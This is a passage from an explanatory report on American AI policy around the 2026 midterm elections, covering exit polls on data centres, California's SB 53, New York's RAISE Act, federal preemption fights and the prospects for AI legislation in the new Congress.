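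Other groups found support for their own causes. Climate Power, a climate campaign, commissioned an exit poll in which battleground voters preferred Democrats on data centres by 21 points (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026)). The libertarian magazine *Reason* did not support the industry's account either, and concluded from the exit polls that the midterms had been a "data center election" (Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026)).

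*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, by Jennifer Huddleston and Gardner (2026) at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, separates AI's role in the campaign, its weight in voters' decisions and ballot measures, and the effect of the results on AI policy. The distinction is useful because the effect on policy could be large even if the other two were small. Hashim thinks the results may have decided what happens to AI, even though AI did not determine who won.

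### The laws that came first

The two most important American laws on advanced AI predate all this. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut their models down. Large technology companies, investors and several members of Congress opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report recommended more transparency, and in September 2025 he signed a milder bill from Wiener, SB 53.

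California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an office to oversee them and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires developers to get permission before building a more powerful system.

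Voters had little direct influence on either law. A few legislators who understood the subject wrote them with help from safety groups such as Encode AI, and experts supplied arguments that a cautious governor could accept. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 made it harder to argue that the industry couldn't work under it. Favorable polls may have reassured politicians, but voters didn't press them on anything like the scale of the Big Ask campaign, with its 200 postcards per MP. Both laws came mostly through the briefing route, which produced disclosure rules that companies could tolerate.

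Some politicians in Washington have tried to stop states from passing such laws. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties had objected to it, mainly because they wanted states to keep the power to regulate matters such as child safety and fake images. The risk of losing control of AI was a minor part of the debate, but the vote also preserved the state laws that address it.

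That December, after another attempt in Congress had failed, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration also pressured state legislators. According to Encode AI, it pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia publicly defied the White House and won his contest for a state Senate seat.

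Trump's position had shifted a little by October 2026, when he announced that several leading developers had agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits. The agreement was voluntary and had no penalties for breaking it. Congress had still not passed a law regulating AI.

### What the new Congress might do

Some members of the new Congress, which meets in January 2027, know AI policy unusually well. Wiener won the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed his 2024 bill. Manny Rutinel, who won in Colorado, sponsored that state's law on discrimination by AI systems.

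A federal law would probably start from the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Hashim expects something stronger to pass in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval for the most powerful models and a narrower clause overriding state law. He made that forecast the morning after the election, when Democrats looked likely to hold 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need the support of four Republicans.

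They would also need the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Hashim suggests Trump might sign such a bill because he hates losing and the companies are toning down their opposition. That is possible, but in September Trump raged online against "doomers", and he can point to the voluntary agreement as an alternative.

Democrats are also divided over AI. In the newsletter article *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) quote a party insider as saying, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." They describe one group that would begin with the easiest measures, such as extending California's and New York's disclosure rules to the whole country. Another has taken up safety groups' demands, including independent audits of advanced models and limits on chip exports. Progressives around Senator Bernie Sanders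 want to pause data centre construction and protect workers, while business-friendly Democrats prefer agreements that share the benefits with local people.

The bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence is the measure closest to what ControlAI wants. Irwin and colleagues think such bans could now get serious consideration for the first time. But unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one in January. It also faces the same filibuster and the same president as a much milder bill. Casar has also promised to bring the heads of AI companies before Congress for questioning. Hearings don't need Trump's signature, so they will probably come first.

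A federal disclosure law would be the easiest of these to pass, but passing it could reduce public demand for limits on what companies can build if Wlezien's thermostat model applies here.
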